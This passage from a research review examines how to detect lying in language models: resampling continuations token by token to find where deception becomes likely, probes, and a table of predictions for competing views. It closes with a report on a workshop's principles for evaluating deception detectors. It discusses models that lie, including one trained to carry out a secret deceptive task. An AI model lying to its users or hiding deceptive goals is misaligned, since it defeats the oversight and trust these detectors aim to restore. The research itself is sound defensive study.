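This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals √(0.5 / M). Fifty continuations give 0.1, so a jump of 0.3 is three standard errors. For a jump of 0.05 to be three standard errors, the standard error must be 0.05/3, and

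M = 0.5 × (3 / 0.05)² = 1,800

Detecting a jump half as large takes four times as many continuations. With 1,800 continuations, noise will push half of all jumps of exactly 0.05 below the threshold, and detecting 90% of them takes about 3,700. Noise would also produce about one false jump towards deception in an 800-token response with no real jumps.

Studies of mathematical reasoning suggest that effects this small matter. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 128 continuations after each plausible next word at points where the choice of word was especially uncertain. On average, the best word led to the right answer 7.3 percentage points more often than the worst. Sampling noise could account for much of this gap, so the true effect of a typical word may be smaller still. With 128 continuations each, five equally good words would show a gap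 of about 10 points by chance when the success rate is near 50%, and about 6 points when it is near 90%. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) estimated a token's value from 256 continuations with the token and 256 without it, which is enough to detect jumps of about 0.13 at three standard errors.

Whether 1,800 samples are affordable depends on the length of the response. For 800 tokens of reasoning, with 400 left to write on average, the total is

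800 × 1,800 × 400 = 576 million tokens

*The Point of No Return* used 91.5 billion tokens to cover 100,000 responses. In this experiment, the same number of tokens would cover only about 160 responses. The sales agent's 20-token reply would need only about 360,000 tokens, so researchers could start with short answers written without any reasoning.

They can also skip many tokens. Let P be the probability with which the model samples the token it actually wrote, and let q be the chance of deception had it written something else. The chance before the token is an average of the two outcomes, which gives

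p_(t−1) = P × p_t + (1 − P) × q

and therefore

p_t − p_(t−1) = (1 − P) × (p_t − q)

Writing a token can't change the chance of deception by more than 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of at least 0.95 can therefore change it by at most 0.05, however important the token looks, and needs no resampling.

The main confound is that feeding a text back into a model doesn't exactly restore the state in which the model wrote it, because rounding errors depend on how the software groups its calculations. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on mathematics problems, at tokens where the model had been close to choosing another word. The study estimated whether each chosen word had helped, hurt or made no difference. Repeating the estimate from the saved state changed the result for 9% to 23% of tokens, and re-feeding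 the text changed it 14 to 28 percentage points more often.

Rounding differences that depend on how continuations are grouped probably matter less with 1,800 samples. Matteson's runs mostly used 4 to 16 continuations and the same random seeds each time, so small rounding differences were enough to change some continuations. The errors averaged out to roughly zero, and most of the changes were to or from "no difference". But they also changed which tokens passed a threshold, and a search for commitment points relies on such a threshold. Software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the grouping removed the disagreements entirely.

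A jump in p_t doesn't show what the activations contain, so researchers would want to probe the same tokens. Yang and colleagues did this for mathematics and found that linear probes could rank plausible words by how often they led to the right answer. Some did better than probes given only the word's identity. A probe for commitment to a lie needs the same comparison with a word-only probe, because words such as "however" might often precede honest answers in every model.

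### Results that would count against each view

| Design | Lie signal at the word | Falsehood signal at the word | Lasting deceptive state | Commitment point | Whole-response property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, opposite beliefs (proposal) | Difference only at the agent's own false word | Difference at the false word, whoever says it | Difference from the first word of the reply | Possible rise before the false word | No difference at any single token |
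| One lie in a long answer (proposal) | Peak at the lie only | Peaks at the lie and the quotation | High throughout, wherever the lie falls | Possible rise before the lie | Flat |
| Shifted labels (published method) | Best with no shift | Best with no shift | No shift picks out the labelled token | An earlier shift may work | Every shift fails |
| One token or many (proposal) | The completing token is enough | The completing token is enough, except to exclude quotations | Any token works, and mixing does no harm | Tokens after the commitment work better | Only many tokens work, and mixing destroys the signal |
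| Patching by position (proposal, published procedure) | The false word affects later answers about honesty | The false word affects later answers about the facts | One word does little, but a long stretch does more | Patches near the commitment change whether the model lies | Positions matter mainly in combination |
| Resampling at every token (published method) | No prediction | No prediction | High from the start | Jump before the false word | No prediction |

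The patching predictions assume that the model uses the signal. A null result would count against the signal's influence, but the signal could still exist. One failed probe can't rule out a signal either. A failure is stronger evidence against one if the researchers trained the probe on many kinds of lies that the model wrote itself, tried every layer, and showed that the same method can find a signal they had planted.

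With that condition, the lie-signal view would be in doubt if no probe could distinguish the agent's own false "fine" from the same word in a quotation, even after training on that distinction. This result would not count against the falsehood-signal view. That view would fail if known falsehoods and honest mistakes had the same scores at the word that completes the claim, once the researchers had matched the words for probability.

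The view that a lying model is in a lasting state would be hard to defend if the words before a lie scored no higher than the same words from an honest agent with the same temptation. If researchers moved the lie and the peak in scores moved with it, that wouldn't refute the view by itself, because a model could have both a lasting state and a signal at the words that state the lie.

The commitment hypothesis is best tested as a claim about how often p_t jumps. It would be wrong for a given kind of lie if p_t usually stayed level until the false word, or was already close to 1 when the response began. Slow drift in p_t would also count against it. A single-token probe that matched the best many-token probe on unseen deception would refute the whole-response view for that kind of deception. Misleading truths and omissions are the most useful test cases, because single-token probes have already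 done well on short lies.

### What researchers ask of a detector

On 13 February 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI gathered about 25 researchers from AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent groups to discuss how to evaluate deception detectors. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that they voted on 15 principles, two of which they had added themselves. Five came out as requirements for any serious paper:

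- say how one knows whether the model is actually lying
- state what would have to change for the method to stop working
- test the method outside the data it was trained on
- define exactly what it is meant to detect
- say what kinds of text it was tested on, such as the model's own writing or somebody else's

The confounds above most often threaten the first and fourth requirements. The fifth would also require clearer labelling of much of the evidence in earlier sections, since many probes were trained on text that another model or a person had written.

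Participants agreed less on other points. Seven wanted to require every paper to state its intended balance between missed lies and false alarms, five thought this useful but not necessary, and two thought it neither useful nor necessary. One suggestion was to require it for detectors in use but not for research papers. Robustness to training against the detector had the least support, with nine of 16 votes for dropping it as a principle. Several participants thought it was important but too large a question to require every new method to address.

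In the workshop's favourite test, which is quite different from the six designs, one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task, and another team, which may question the model, tries to catch it. This shows whether a detector is useful against an opponent, but catching the model wouldn't show which tokens gave it away. The participants rated simple transcripts of instructed lying among the least informative options, which is a reason to run the six designs on lies that models tell without being instructed to.

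They also disagreed about how large a model has to be for its results to count as evidence. One group thought a lie detector tested on a model with 2 billion parameters was "likely useless" as evidence, while others would accept results from a 7-billion-parameter Llama. On the stricter view, the April 2025 probe, which ran on a model with half a billion parameters, shows only that the method can work. Resampling the agent's 20-token reply would be feasible on much larger models, but the design with opposite beliefs requires fine-tuning and verifying two copies of each model.
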